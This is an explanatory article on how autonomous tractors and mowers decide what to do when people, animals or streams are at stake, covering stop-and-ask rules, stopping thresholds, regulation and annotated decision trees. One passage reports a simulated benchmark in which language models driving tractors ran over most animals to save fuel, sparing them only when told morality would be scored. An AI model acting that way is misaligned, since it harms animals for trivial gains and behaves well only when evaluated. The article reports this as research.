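# Moral Decision Procedures for Autonomous Farm Machines

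## Which decisions of a farm machine are moral decisions?

An autonomous farm machine is a tractor, mower, sprayer, harvester or field robot that works with no operator on board or steering it. These machines work among people, livestock, wild animals, crops and streams, and some of their possible actions are better for one of these and worse for another. A moral decision procedure is a stated method for choosing an action in such cases. Philosophers and engineers have proposed four main ways to build one: write fixed rules, calculate and compare the value of the outcomes, treat the situation as a game between parties who react to one another, or fit the machine's verdicts to recorded human judgements. Most of the evidence about these methods comes from road vehicles and small prototypes. How well any of them suits a farm depends on what a farm machine has to decide.

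### The machines and how they work

The word "robot" has no agreed definition. Sparrow and Howard (2020), in *Robots in Agriculture*, use it for programmable machines with sensors and actuators (motors, valves and other parts that produce movement) that can move themselves or other things, a definition they admit includes dishwashers. The farm applications they list include milking stations, robotic shearing and drones that round up livestock. Nleya, Ndlovu and Velempini (2026), in *Food's future*, mention several ways reviewers classify field machines: by type of work, how the machine moves, type of control and the setting it works in. For moral purposes the type of work probably matters most, because a mower's blades and a sprayer's chemicals can do quite different kinds of harm.

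Sparrow and Howard wrote in 2020 that mobile field robots had little presence in farming. That has since changed, though unevenly. U.S. Sugar, a cane grower in Florida, runs five driverless John Deere tractors round the clock to prepare and cultivate land. Power Progress' *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (2026) describes a command station from which one operator oversees several of them at once. Morgan's *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (2026) reports that a Kentucky farmer now plants his 2,000 acres (about 800 hectares) without a driver, using a retrofit kit, a fairly small tractor and an eight-row planter. A wine company uses a Kubota tractor with built-in autonomy to mow and cultivate under its vines, according to Power Progress' *Kubota unveils autonomous solution, concept robot* (2026). A retrofit kit from the manufacturer AGCO needs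 little more than a map of the field to plan and carry out simple soil cultivation, according to Mark's *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (2026).

Fully independent machines are further off. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* summarises a study by Hexagon, which has a commercial interest because it sells positioning technology to this market. Even Hexagon expects hybrid machines, which a farmer drives to the field and then leaves to work alone, to dominate in the near future.

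All these machines repeat the same cycle of sensing, planning and acting many times a second. A satellite receiver gives the machine's position, and other sensors detect what is around it. *A Survey of Environmental Perception for Unmanned Ground Agricultural Machinery* divides obstacle detection methods into those that use camera images, those that use point clouds and those that combine the two. Camera images help software recognise what an object is, but they contain no explicit depth and work less well in difficult surroundings. Point clouds are sets of measured points in three dimensions, usually from a laser scanner. They give accurate shape and distance, but they take a lot of computation to process and are somewhat sensitive to noise. The survey rates the combined methods as more accurate and more robust. Planning software then uses the map, the route and the detections to choose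 a path and a speed, and a control system sends commands to the steering, the brakes and any tool the tractor is pulling.

A detector produces a score, which engineers can, with some care, turn into a probability that the thing in the grass is an animal. Mud, fog and rain make that probability less reliable. The machine also can't always ask a human. According to FarmingUK's summary of its study, Hexagon warns of poor mobile coverage and calls for equipment that keeps operating safely when the connection drops.

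### Emergencies, repeated trade-offs and design choices

Most decisions a farm machine makes have no moral content. For example, whether to drill the north end of a field first is a question about fuel. A decision is moral when the options affect the interests of people, animals or the environment differently. On a farm, such decisions come in three kinds.

The obvious moral decisions arise in emergencies, when a person or an animal is ahead of a moving machine. Ayris and Rose (2023), in *Social and ethical considerations for agricultural robotics*, list injury to workers, or to members of the public on or near farmland, among ten prominent ethical concerns about farm robots. The usual answer is a stop-and-ask rule, under which the machine halts at any obstacle it cannot classify as harmless and waits for a human to decide.

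Repeated trade-offs are easier to overlook, because no single instance looks like a moral decision. If a mower's detector is set to respond more readily to warm patches in the grass, the mower loses a few minutes to each unnecessary stop but kills fewer animals. Whoever chooses that setting makes a trade-off that is then repeated thousands of times in a season. *Automated Detection and Recognition of Wildlife Using Thermal Cameras* describes earlier attempts to find animals in the crop while avoiding unnecessary stops. Deciding how close a sprayer should go to a hedge or a stream involves a similar trade-off. A wider untreated strip beside a stream gives up some crop but spares some of what lives in the water, and half a metre more or less is never an emergency. Sparrow and Howard add that robots could make the outcome worse, since cheaper application might lead farmers to spray more, and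 farmers might use stronger products once no human has to apply them.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested a choice of this sort, between sparing an animal and saving fuel. Nine large language models (AI programs that read and produce text) drove tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it, which used no extra fuel, swerve, which usually took two units of fuel or none, or leave the pasture altogether, which took more. In the example game the tank held 208 units. The models ran over between 0.4% and 98.8% of the animals, but all of them avoided the rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they evidently understood the controls. When the briefing named morality as one of the things the crew would be scored on, five of the six models with a reasoning mode killed fewer than 6% of the animals they met. Without that item,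 all six killed more than 84%.

This grid game tests language models rather than the perception and planning software of a commercial tractor, so the percentages can't be applied to real fields. The structure of the problem does carry over. Sparing an animal required very little sacrifice and harmed no one else, and the outcome depended largely on the instructions someone had written beforehand.

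Moral decisions include the choices that developers fix at design time, above all what the sensors learn to recognise. If nobody put partridges into the training data, the software may classify a sitting partridge as grass. *Visual Perception and Autonomous Navigation Control for Orchard Robots* includes a scheme that sorts obstacles into real and fake ones, and somebody had to decide which things belong in each group. According to *No Effect of a Commercially Used Odor Repellent for Roe Deer*, drones with thermal cameras can find up to 100% of roe deer fawns before mowing, but these searches mostly ignore small animals, ground-nesting birds and insects. A developer who copied that practice into a driverless mower would rank fawns above leverets (young hares) and nesting birds, perhaps without noticing. The ranking would apply in every meadow the mower entered, and no later decision by the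 machine could correct it, because a procedure for weighing interests can only weigh those of animals the sensors detect.

### How a field differs from a road

A farm machine will probably seldom face anything like the trolley problem, the starting point for much of the philosophical writing on self-driving cars. In this thought experiment, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it to kill one.

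Speed is the main difference between farm machines and cars. The introduction to *Automatic Detection of Animals in Mowing Operations Using Thermal Cameras* gives working speeds above 15 km/h and working widths above 14 metres for modern grass cutting. That is fast for a mower but very slow for a road vehicle. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car at 80 km/h needs about 28 times the distance of a mower at 15 km/h with the same braking force per tonne. A hayfield also has hardly anyone in it and no traffic behind the tractor, so an abrupt stop usually causes only a delay, whereas stopping a car in a motorway lane creates a new danger.

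Private land has fewer bystanders, though Ayris and Rose's mention of the public makes clear that a field may not be empty. It also has fewer witnesses. A leveret killed in a silage crop, unlike a dog killed on a road, mostly goes unnoticed. This worries Sparrow and Howard, who argue that an organisation may come to tolerate more harm to animals if few people see what its robots do.

Cukor, Bartoška and colleagues (2019) explain in *Use of aerial thermography to reduce mortality of roe deer fawns* that a fawn reacts to danger by pressing itself against the ground. Leverets also lie still. This habit protects them from predators but is fatal in front of a mower. Partridges and pheasants on the nest face a similar risk. The mower's noise therefore can't be relied on to drive animals away, and the mower has to detect animals that are hiding. *Spatial scaling in bed-site selection by roe deer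 fawns*, a study of more than 600 bed sites, notes that dense vegetation makes fawns hard to detect and that the temperature difference between fawn and meadow is greatest in the early morning and shrinks as the sun warms the grass. A mower with a thermal camera will therefore detect fawns less reliably at noon than at dawn, and a decision procedure that ignores this will make different mistakes at different hours.

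Width also matters more than it does on a road. At 15 km/h, a mower 14 metres wide covers about 21 hectares an hour. *Automated Detection and Recognition of Wildlife Using Thermal Cameras* criticises an older infrared search system because it could check only about 3 hectares an hour in suitable weather. At that rate, searching all the grass would take seven hours for each hour of mowing, which partly explains why farmers do not search the whole field first.

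Unlike a car, which emits pollutants as a by-product, a sprayer releases chemicals on purpose. The harm may appear later and somewhere else, and an emergency brake can't prevent it. Ryan, van der Burg and Bogaardt (2021), in *Identifying key ethical debates for autonomous robots in agri-food*, point out that farm robots can leak toxic material and pollute land beyond the farm.

These differences suggest that farm machines rarely face forced choices between victims and often face graded trade-offs. This is an inference from speeds, terrain and animal behaviour, and accident records do not yet back it up. Ayris and Rose noted in 2023 that there was little empirical data because many of these robots were not yet working at scale. Ryan and colleagues similarly hold that planting, harvesting and soil testing probably demand less moral decision-making than the work of robots that deal directly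 with people, though they expect the question to matter more as the machines become more independent. They also cite a manager at a large European agribusiness who thought the damage a malfunctioning robot could do in one day was nearly negligible. That may be right, but it is a poor guide to repeated trade-offs, where the harm of each decision is small or improbable and the number of decisions is very large.

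Ryan and colleagues also describe a self-driving tractor that mistakes a rock for a dog, swerves, and kills a farmer. The designer created most of this problem by allowing the tractor to swerve, although the case looks like a real dilemma. If the tractor had braked in a straight line, it would have stopped short of the rock and hurt nobody.

Some exceptions are harder to design away. On a steep, wet slope, a heavy tractor may slide if it brakes hard or roll over if it turns across the slope, so stopping is no longer the safe default and the machine may have to choose where to slide. *Navigation and Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Field Robots in Precision Agriculture* warns that basic motion-planning algorithms generally ignore slope and curvature, so the software may not even detect such a situation. On a public road between two fields, other vehicles approach from behind at several times the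 tractor's speed, and stopping for a hare puts their drivers at risk. The hybrid arrangement in Hexagon's study avoids this by having a person drive on the road. If later machines drive themselves between fields, they will face the same dilemmas as self-driving cars. Sensors may also detect an animal only when it is already within the braking distance, but then the machine has very little choice left.

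### Safe by design, or reasoning about ethics

A machine can behave acceptably in all these situations without anything resembling moral thought. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor drew the distinctions that most later writers use. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is the robotic camel jockey in Qatar, which reduces the demand for child riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as safety features. Examples are a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount, and an aircraft device that warns the pilot when the ground is too close. An explicit ethical agent identifies ethically relevant information, applies general principles to it, and can reasonably resolve conflicts between those principles. A full ethical agent also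 has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and the standard example is a normal adult human.

A tractor that halts at every unknown obstacle is an implicit ethical agent. It is safe because its makers thought about safety, and its program does not need to contain any moral principles. Moor thought robot builders should not settle for implicit agents and recommended that they aim for explicit ones. Some philosophers doubt that machines should be explicit ethical agents at all.

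The boundary is less sharp for farm machines than Moor's examples suggest. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, describe explicit agents as those whose normative premises (their assumptions about what is right or what matters) appear directly in the program or its reasoning. Suppose one mower stops when the probability of an animal passes 0.5 and another stops at 0.1. Neither program mentions ethics, but the second mower gives up far more working time for each animal it saves, and that is a moral position. An explicit procedure would state this position where a farmer or a regulator could read it and object. Stating it matters a good deal for repeated trade-offs, because the machine is weighing animals against working time whether or not anyone has written down how. It may not matter much in emergencies, since stopping is usually right on any view.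 Tolmeijer and colleagues also point out that doing nothing when the right answer is in dispute has a moral side too.

Tolmeijer and colleagues, whose survey covers 48 ethical machines, classify where the principles come from using a scheme that Allen, Smit and Wallach proposed in 2005. In a top-down method, people write down what they already believe about right and wrong, and engineers translate it into a program. The behaviour is predictable, but meaning can get lost in the translation. For example, engineers who program the rule "Never spray within five metres of a watercourse" have to decide whether a dry ditch counts as one. In a bottom-up method, the machine learns from labelled examples. A developer might show farmers, vets and gamekeepers several thousand recorded scenes from mowing, ask what the machine should have done, and fit a model to the answers. The model may learn the wrong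 pattern or fail on a scene unlike any in its training data. Hybrid methods combine the two, for instance with a written ban on moving towards a person and learned weights for everything else.

Top-down designers usually start from one of two families of moral theory. Deontology judges an action by whether it follows moral rules or duties. Consequentialism judges an action by its outcomes, and the best action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) observes that both appeal to engineers because computers easily follow rules and maximise functions, but argues that the strategy has several shortcomings. On a farm, uncertainty causes trouble for both. A rule against knowingly mowing over an animal becomes unclear when the machine is only 30% sure that an animal is there, and to calculate outcomes, somebody must decide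 how much mowing time a fawn's life is worth.

### The mowing case

We can compare the methods using a simple example. A driverless mower is cutting tall grass in late spring when its thermal camera detects a warm object ahead. The sensors have ruled out a person. The object is a fawn with probability 0.3; otherwise it is something harmless, such as a sun-warmed stone. The mower has three options. Carrying on loses no time but kills the fawn if there is one. Stopping loses 5 minutes whether or not there is a fawn, and no fawn dies. Making a slow pass with the cutter raised loses 1 minute and reduces the risk to one fifth, so the chance of a death is 0.3 × 1/5 = 0.06.

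| Action | Time lost | Chance that a fawn dies |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 minutes | 0.30 |
| Slow pass | 1 minute | 0.06 |
| Stop | 5 minutes | 0 |

All these numbers, including the one fifth, the 0.3 and the minutes, are illustrative assumptions. *Automated Detection and Recognition of Wildlife Using Thermal Cameras* does list lower speed and a higher cut among its suggestions for reducing wildlife deaths. The case also leaves out a lot, including the doe, the farmer's feelings about finding a dead fawn, and the chance that the detector is badly calibrated and its 0.3 should be 0.1.

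The choice is harder over a whole season than in a single encounter, where many people would simply stop. Suppose the mower meets 40 such objects. If it always carries on, it loses no time and kills 12 fawns on average. If it always stops, it kills none but loses 200 minutes, and 28 of the 40 stops are false stops. If it always makes the slow pass, it loses 40 minutes and kills 2.4 fawns on average. Stopping every time instead of making the slow pass thus takes another 2 hours and 40 minutes and saves an average of 2.4 fawns. Somebody has to decide before the season starts whether that is worth it.

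## What do today's machines do when something is in the way?

Commercial driverless tractors follow some version of the stop-and-ask rule. John Deere's first autonomous tractor, which the company planned to ship in autumn 2022, is a well-documented case. It pulled a chisel plough across open fields, where obstacles are probably easier to detect than in tall grass.

### Deere's first version, step by step

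Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022) describes the procedure, relying mostly on Gaurav Bansal, an engineering director at Deere's subsidiary Blue River Technology. Six pairs of stereo cameras cover the tractor's surroundings. The two cameras in each pair view the same scene from slightly different positions, so the software can calculate how far away things are. Three times a second, a neural network (a program that has learned from labelled examples) assigns every pixel to one of five classes: ground, sky, trees, large objects, or the tool the tractor is pulling. "Ground" means anything the tractor can drive over. "Large objects" include vehicles, buildings, rocks and animals.

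If an unknown object comes within about 10 metres, the tractor stops and sends its images to several people, who review them independently. If they all agree that nothing is there, they restart the tractor. This takes about 23 seconds. If the object is real, the farmer gets a notification and can either send the tractor round it, which leaves a small patch unworked, or come and move the object. Bansal calls this choice a business decision.

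Ten metres seems to be enough for a self-driving tractor to stop on level ground. Fierce Electronics' *John Deere posed actors in fields to train AI for self-driving tractors* gives a top speed of 14 mph, or 6.3 metres per second. Miller's *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* gives the time to classify an image as about a tenth of a second. If an object appears just after the cameras have taken a frame, the tractor travels about 2.7 metres before the software can request a stop. Stopping in the remaining 7.3 metres requires a deceleration of about 2.7 metres per second squared, roughly a quarter of gravitational acceleration. A tractor could probably manage that on dry soil, but perhaps not on a wet slope.

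A false stop is a halt for something that turns out to be harmless. Deere had more of these than it expected, partly because of birds. Miller reports that the tractor kept stopping for birds in front of the cameras, so Deere added a class called "floaters" and programmed the tractor to keep going, on the grounds that birds fly away. That is true of a bird in flight but not of one sitting on a nest, so the exception is only as good as the software's ability to tell them apart. Adding the class also settled a moral question, whether the tractor should stop for a bird.

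The reviewers came from SparkAI, a New York start-up that Deere bought after using its service for several years. They handle cases such as a dark strip that might be a ditch or a shadow. Farmers get a report at the end of the job but don't hear about each false stop as it happens. So the first person to review a case works for the manufacturer and has probably never seen the field.

### Current machines

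The second-generation kit that John Deere (2025) announced has 16 cameras on the cab roof. A Deere manager told AgriNews (2025) that the cameras replace the operator and that the tractor can stop quicker than a person could react. That claim is only about reaction time, and a quick reaction doesn't help if the software fails to recognise what is in the way. At that point Deere offered the upgrade only for maize and soybean fields in the Midwest, but it opened orders in 47 states that November.

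The fullest recent account of what these tractors do comes from a dealer. Kramer (2026), in *What We've Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage*, interviewed Tyler Zima, who manages tillage and autonomy products at RDO Equipment. Zima describes a graded response:

| What the tractor detects | What it does | What happens before it carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | Stops | The dust clears and the tractor restarts itself |
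| Water | Stops, or may try to go round | Depends on the size of the puddle or pond |
| An object it can't drive over | Stops and sends five pictures to Blue River | Blue River approves a route round it or calls for the operator |
| A person or a vehicle | Stops and leaves autonomous mode | An operator comes back to the field |

Kramer describes the third case differently, as a choice the farmer makes on a phone. Either way, Deere has kept the stop-and-ask rule and now varies who may restart the tractor. When the tractor stops for a person, nobody can clear the stop remotely, which is stricter than the 2022 description. Zima's list doesn't mention animals, but if the software still groups them with rocks, as it did in 2022, it would treat a cow as an object to drive round.

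The app offers to start autonomous work only when the user is about 150 feet (46 metres) away, and the tractor honks and flashes its lights before it moves. Somebody must already have driven the field boundary, so that the map doesn't place a fence post inside the working area.

AGCO's OutRun kit, which at first drove the tractor that carries grain away from a combine harvester, uses different sensors. DTN/Progressive Farmer's *A Look at AGCO's Autonomous Grain Cart* (2024) describes lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and Doppler radar, which measures how fast an object is moving. Miller's *AGCO's Trimble PTx Adds Tillage Capability to Its OutRun Autonomous Technology* (2025) reports that OutRun works only inside boundaries set by the operator. It also pauses when its position becomes too uncertain, and the operator has to resume it once accuracy returns. This extends the stop-and-ask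 rule from doubt about an object to doubt about the machine's position, which matters because even a tractor that detects obstacles perfectly can do harm if it is ten metres outside its field.

### When is a stop worth it?

The stop-and-ask rule contains a judgement about risk that a short calculation makes explicit. Suppose a machine can only carry on or stop, and that stopping prevents the harm entirely. Let p be the probability that carrying on causes the harm. Let H be the harm weight, which is the number of minutes of lost work that somebody would accept to prevent the harm. Let C be the cost of a stop, also in minutes. Carrying on then has an expected cost of p × H, while stopping costs C whatever the object turns out to be. Stopping is better when

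p × H > C, which is the same as p > C/H.

The ratio C/H is the stopping threshold, the probability of harm above which stopping is better than carrying on. In the mowing case p is 0.3 and C is 5 minutes, so stopping beats carrying on if a fawn's life is worth more than 5/0.3, or about 17 minutes of work. (The slow pass is a third option, which needs a fuller calculation.)

The threshold is far lower for a person. If H is 1,000,000 minutes, an illustrative figure equal to a little over eight years of full-time work, and C is 5 minutes, the threshold is 5 in a million. The mower should stop even if the probability that no one will be hurt is 99.999%, because that still leaves a risk of 10 in a million. Many people would set H higher, which would lower the threshold further.

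Remote review lowers C. If a stop takes 23 seconds (0.38 minutes) instead of 5 minutes, the threshold falls to about 0.38 in a million, thirteen times lower. The developer can then use a more sensitive detector, because a hundred false stops would take only 38 minutes instead of more than eight hours.

The mowing case shows how much this could matter for animals. Of the 40 warm objects the mower meets in a season, 28 are harmless. If reviewers clear those in 23 seconds each and the 12 fawns still take 5 minutes each, stopping every time takes about 71 minutes rather than 200. The extra time per fawn saved, compared with always making the slow pass, falls from 67 minutes to about 13. This assumes that a reviewer can tell a fawn from a warm stone in a picture of tall grass, which is much harder than recognising a rock on ploughed soil.

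The formula also makes the accepted risk to a bystander depend on how far away the farmer is. If a false stop means that the farmer must drive back to the field and loses half an hour, the threshold for a person rises to 30 in a million, and the machine would accept six times as much risk. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to set the threshold for people separately and reduce the lost time in some other way.

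### Why sensors can't certify such small probabilities

A threshold of 5 in a million is useful only if the software can distinguish a risk of 2 in a million from a risk of 20 in a million. To check this, an engineer could collect objects that the software rated as safe to drive over and find out what each one really was. Suppose they find no people among n independent cases. If the true rate of people were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p) to the power n, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. The engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 5 in a million takes 600,000 cases with no people, and showing that it is below 0.38 in a million takes nearly 8 million.

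This test is demanding even with Deere's image library, which Miller puts at 500 million images. People had labelled about 500,000 of them. Images used to train the software can't also serve as an independent check on it. Consecutive frames from one tractor show almost the same scene, so a thousand of them may amount to only one test case.

The result would also apply only to conditions like those in the test, so a developer who tested on dry stubble in October would learn little about how the machine performs on wet grass in June. Nleya and colleagues write that most existing farm robots can't operate reliably in mud, fog, rain or extreme temperatures. At a trade panel reported in iVT International's *Industry panel charts the road ahead for off-highway autonomy*, Danfoss control engineer Agni Biswas called autonomy "a probability-based game" and argued that the hardest part is finding the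 conditions in which a system fails.

Nobody can measure the tiny probabilities that the formula calls for, so the machine should stop whenever it can't positively classify something as harmless. This is probably the best argument for stop-and-ask as a rule about people, but it only covers objects that the software flags. If the network labels a child lying in the crop as "ground", the tractor doesn't stop and no reviewer receives a picture. Lowering C doesn't help that child unless the developer also makes the detector more sensitive.

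The reviewers can make mistakes too. Suppose three of them review each stop, and each misses a real person one time in a hundred. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same person only one time in a million. But they look at the same pictures, and a person hidden behind maize is hidden from all three, so the real figure could be much closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million.

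### What detectors get wrong

With the same sensors and program, fewer missed obstacles usually mean more false stops. Better sensors or more training data can reduce both.

Researchers have studied detection far more than the risks that remain after it. The University of Illinois' *Automated agricultural machinery requires new approaches to ensuring safety* summarises a 2023 review by Guy Roger Aby and Salah Issa of more than 60 papers on the safety of automated farm machinery. Most of the papers dealt with how machines sense obstacles and respond to them. Few dealt with risk assessment or with how people and machines work together, although some harvesting robots share their workspace with pickers.

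The review groups obstacles into those above ground level, such as rocks and trees, those below it, such as ditches and holes, and those that move, such as people, animals and other machines. It favours combining several types of sensor. Deere's tillage kit relies on cameras alone, but AgWeb's *John Deere Introducing Next Generation Perception Autonomy Kits* describes an orchard version with seven cameras and three lidar sensors.

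Deere also trains its software to recognise people specifically. Deere's Joseph Liefer told Fierce Electronics that the company wanted something more definite than stopping for anything unfamiliar. It hired actors of different shapes, sizes and races to pose in fields, in shadow and in bright sun. This training should make the software less likely to miss people who are standing in view. It helps less with someone asleep in long grass or a child between rows of maize, where the plants hide most of the body.

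The technical accounts by Vision Systems Design and Miller give the number of cameras, images and network parameters, but not the share of people or animals that the system misses. The dealer's experience gives a rough idea of the false stops. Zima told Kramer that in 2024 the tractors stopped for many things they shouldn't have and spent little time working. In autumn 2025 seven customer tractors were in use over roughly 70 days, and on almost half of those days the dealer recorded at least five hours of running time, not necessarily continuous. That is a clear improvement, but it could mean either that the software got better at recognising harmless things or merely that it stops less readily, and only a count of misses could settle which.

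### What the rules require

Baillie, Torrance and colleagues (2020), in *Review of Technologies, Regulations and Operating Standards*, found a lack of performance expectations, test protocols and assessment criteria for autonomous machines in the field. Some now exist, and Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025) review the main ones in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture*.

The international standard ISO 18497:2024 gives design principles for partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous farm machinery, and covers how manufacturers should verify safety and inform users about remaining risks. Test protocols based on it use two zones around the machine. An obstacle in the outer warning zone should trigger an alarm, and one in the inner hazard zone should bring the machine to a safe state, normally a stop. The standard test obstacle represents a seated human body.

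The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It is the first European law to include "autonomous mobile machinery", which it defines as mobile machinery that ensures its essential safety functions in its travel and working area without constant interaction from an operator. According to Piovaccari and colleagues, autonomous machines whose safety systems use machine learning fall into a high-risk group that needs official certification. Tractors have their own EU regulation, 167/2013, which does not address autonomous vehicles.

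No internationally recognised certification scheme exists yet, so Japan and France have each drafted tests. In the Japanese tractor test, three standard obstacles are placed in front of the machine and three behind it, and the tractor must give a warning and stop without touching them. The test also covers communication failures. It is designed for an operator supervising from in or near the field, which is closer oversight than Deere's customers have when they leave the farm.

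The French tests go further on detection. One puts the machine's sensors in a chamber with artificial fog and rain. Another uses a heated child dummy, placed in a field or between orchard rows, standing, lying in the direction of travel or lying across it. This test comes closest to the case of the hidden child, but passing it establishes much less than the stopping threshold requires. If a machine stops for the dummy 30 times out of 30, the same arithmetic as before gives 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about one dummy in ten.

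Piovaccari and colleagues describe all these tests as using an object shaped like a person. The Japanese protocol counts wild animals among the obstacles a tractor may meet, but it uses the same seated figure to represent every obstacle. A mower could presumably pass every test and still run over fawns, since a fawn pressed to the ground is much smaller and lower than a seated adult.

As of 2022, US federal farm rules did not specifically address autonomous equipment, according to the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*. California's stricter workplace safety code requires self-propelled farm equipment to have an operator at the controls. The state adopted this rule in the 1970s to prevent rollovers and to stop workers jumping off moving machines, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*.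 Operators may be away from the driving seat only if they stay within 10 feet (3 metres) of the controls and the machine goes no faster than 2 mph.

The state safety board has refused two petitions to relax this rule, one from 2019 and one from the manufacturer Monarch Tractor in 2021. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that the board had not given formal notice of any new rule by 31 August 2026. An advisory committee of manufacturers, growers, unions and engineers last met in August 2025.

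Driverless work in fields without workers may still be legal in California. Agri-Pulse reports that a memo from Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, allows driverless tractors if no workers are in the danger zone. A county agricultural commissioner similarly told The Mendocino Voice that a field without employees isn't a place of employment, but the newspaper adds that Cal/OSHA has not confirmed this interpretation. If a sensor can't be shown to keep the chance of hitting someone below 5 in a million, keeping people out of the field may reduce that chance more than a better camera would. But a field without workers may still have walkers, children or animals in it.

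### Accident records

There is little evidence about how safe these machines are. Issa told the University of Illinois that engineers usually assess risk from historical data, which did not yet exist for autonomous farm machines. When Cal/OSHA considered the 2019 petition, it found a "dearth of empirical study" of their safety.

California then tried to rely on a trial of Monarch's driver-optional tractor. In August 2021, Cal/OSHA temporarily allowed two employers to run it under set conditions, and the board later told its staff to follow the results. Monarch laid off 97 workers in November 2025. Michael Miiller, who represented wine-grape growers on the advisory committee, told The Mendocino Voice that the unions wanted data from California workplaces but existing law made it impossible to collect. The commissioner's office keeps no inventory of the driverless machines in the county, so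 it couldn't calculate an accident rate even if someone reported an accident.

Data from other states could fill part of the gap, but it would take many hours of operation. A fleet that ran for 10,000 hours without injuring anyone could still, at 95% confidence, have a true rate of up to 3 injuries per 10,000 hours. The comparison with ordinary tractors also has to include injuries to drivers. When a tractor rolls over with nobody in the cab, no driver is hurt, and this benefit could outweigh some added risk to bystanders. Nobody can say whether it does without accident and exposure figures for both kinds of tractor.

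### Where the rule works and where it doesn't

The stop-and-ask rule has several advantages on open ground where people are kept away. A farmer can understand it in a minute. An inspector can test it by putting a dummy in front of the machine and seeing whether it stops. Nobody has to decide in advance what a calf is worth compared with a fence post, because a person will look at the actual case.

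That last advantage is weaker than it sounds. Deere's reviewers answer a factual question, whether something is really there. When something is, the choice between driving round it and removing it is, in Bansal's words, a matter of business. If the object is a nest, nothing in the procedure tells the reviewer or the farmer how much work to give up for it. The rule hands the moral decision to someone else, who may have to make it from five pictures on a phone in the middle of another job. (Who is liable if they get it wrong is a separate problem.)

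The second half of the rule, asking a person, also depends on a connection. Miller reports that the tractor classifies images and triggers the stop on board, so it can halt without a signal. A machine that loses contact should presumably stay where it is until somebody arrives, which is safe in most fields but expensive. According to Kramer, Deere's kit includes a Starlink satellite connection for farms without other coverage, which should make lost contact less common.

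False stops affect safety as well as convenience. One of Zima's customers went to his daughter's volleyball game and occasionally checked his phone while the tractor worked for three or four hours. Buyers are paying for that freedom to leave. If the tractor had alerted him every ten minutes, he might have started approving restarts without looking properly, or asked the dealer to make the detector less sensitive. Remote reviewers spare the farmer most of these alerts, but frequent false stops could make them careless too.

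More seriously, the rule applies only to obstacles, so it does nothing about spray drift. The cabless New Holland tractor in iVT International's report protects the operator from chemicals by removing the operator from the machine, but this doesn't necessarily reduce how much of the chemical reaches other people. Some equipment for limiting this harm already exists. The lidar in Deere's orchard kit helps direct the sprayer to the trees, and Deere loads maps of creeks and waterways into its tractors. But somebody still has to decide the wind speed at which spraying should stop, because a camera that detects obstacles can't determine it.

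## Can moral rules about animals be written in advance?

A farmer or manufacturer could decide before the season what a nest is worth and program the answer into the machine, rather than leaving the farmer to decide on the spot. Oliver Bendel, an ethicist and information systems researcher at the School of Business FHNW in Switzerland, has worked out a way to write such rules about animals, called an annotated decision tree. It is a branching list of yes-or-no tests that lead to an action, with the moral reason for each branch written beside it. Bendel intends these trees mainly for machines that follow a few simple rules in standard situations (*Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, 2016).

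### How to build a tree

The developer starts by choosing a machine and one task, such as vacuuming or braking. A machine with several tasks needs a separate decision tree for each. Narrowing the task can make even a complicated machine manageable. For example, a self-driving car that always brakes for people and adjusts its braking only for animals never has to compare one human life with another.

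The developer then states the goal, such as saving animals' lives, and lists the endpoints, which are the actions the machine can carry out. Next, the developer writes the questions, starting at the root of the tree with whether anything unusual is happening. Each answer leads to another question or an endpoint. Bendel thinks 10 to 20 questions are manageable. Each should be unambiguous and answerable with the available sensors. Finally, the developer checks the tree for loops, dead ends and errors.

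Every decision tree needs moral annotations, and the developer can add economic and safety reasons. Bendel's example is a car that looks for objects less than 40 metres ahead, though he would replace that fixed distance with a formula that accounts for speed. The car makes an emergency stop for a human, avoids collisions with larger animals and gives rare species special consideration. It does not brake for insects or molluscs. Bendel justifies this last rule on economic grounds, since a car that braked for every insect would hardly move in summer.

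Annotations are useful because other people can check them. For example, if Deere's exception for birds had the note "birds fly away" beside it, a biologist could object that nesting birds don't.

### A tree for the mowing case

Here is a short tree for the driverless mower. The percentages are illustrative.

| Question | If yes | If no | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a warm object in the path? | Go to 2 | Carry on | Economic: stopping costs time |
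| 2. Could it be a person? | Stop and call the operator | Go to 3 | Moral: no saving of time justifies this risk |
| 3. Is the chance of a fawn at least 5%? | Go to 4 | Carry on | Moral: a fawn lies still and can't save itself. Economic: a carcass in the fodder can give cattle botulism |
| 4. Is that chance at least 50%? | Stop | Make a slow pass with the cutter raised | Moral: a likely death justifies a longer delay than an unlikely one |

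*Automatic Detection of Animals in Mowing Operations Using Thermal Cameras* reports the botulism risk and also mentions the distress of farmers who have to kill an injured animal themselves. In the mowing case, the chance of a fawn is 30% and the answers are yes, no, yes and no, so the mower makes a slow pass.

The wording of the questions affects how many fawns the mower kills. If question 3 were "Is it a fawn?", software that reports the most likely answer would output "no", because the object is harmless with probability 0.7. The mower would keep going, and over a season of such encounters it would kill five times as many fawns as it would with the table's wording.

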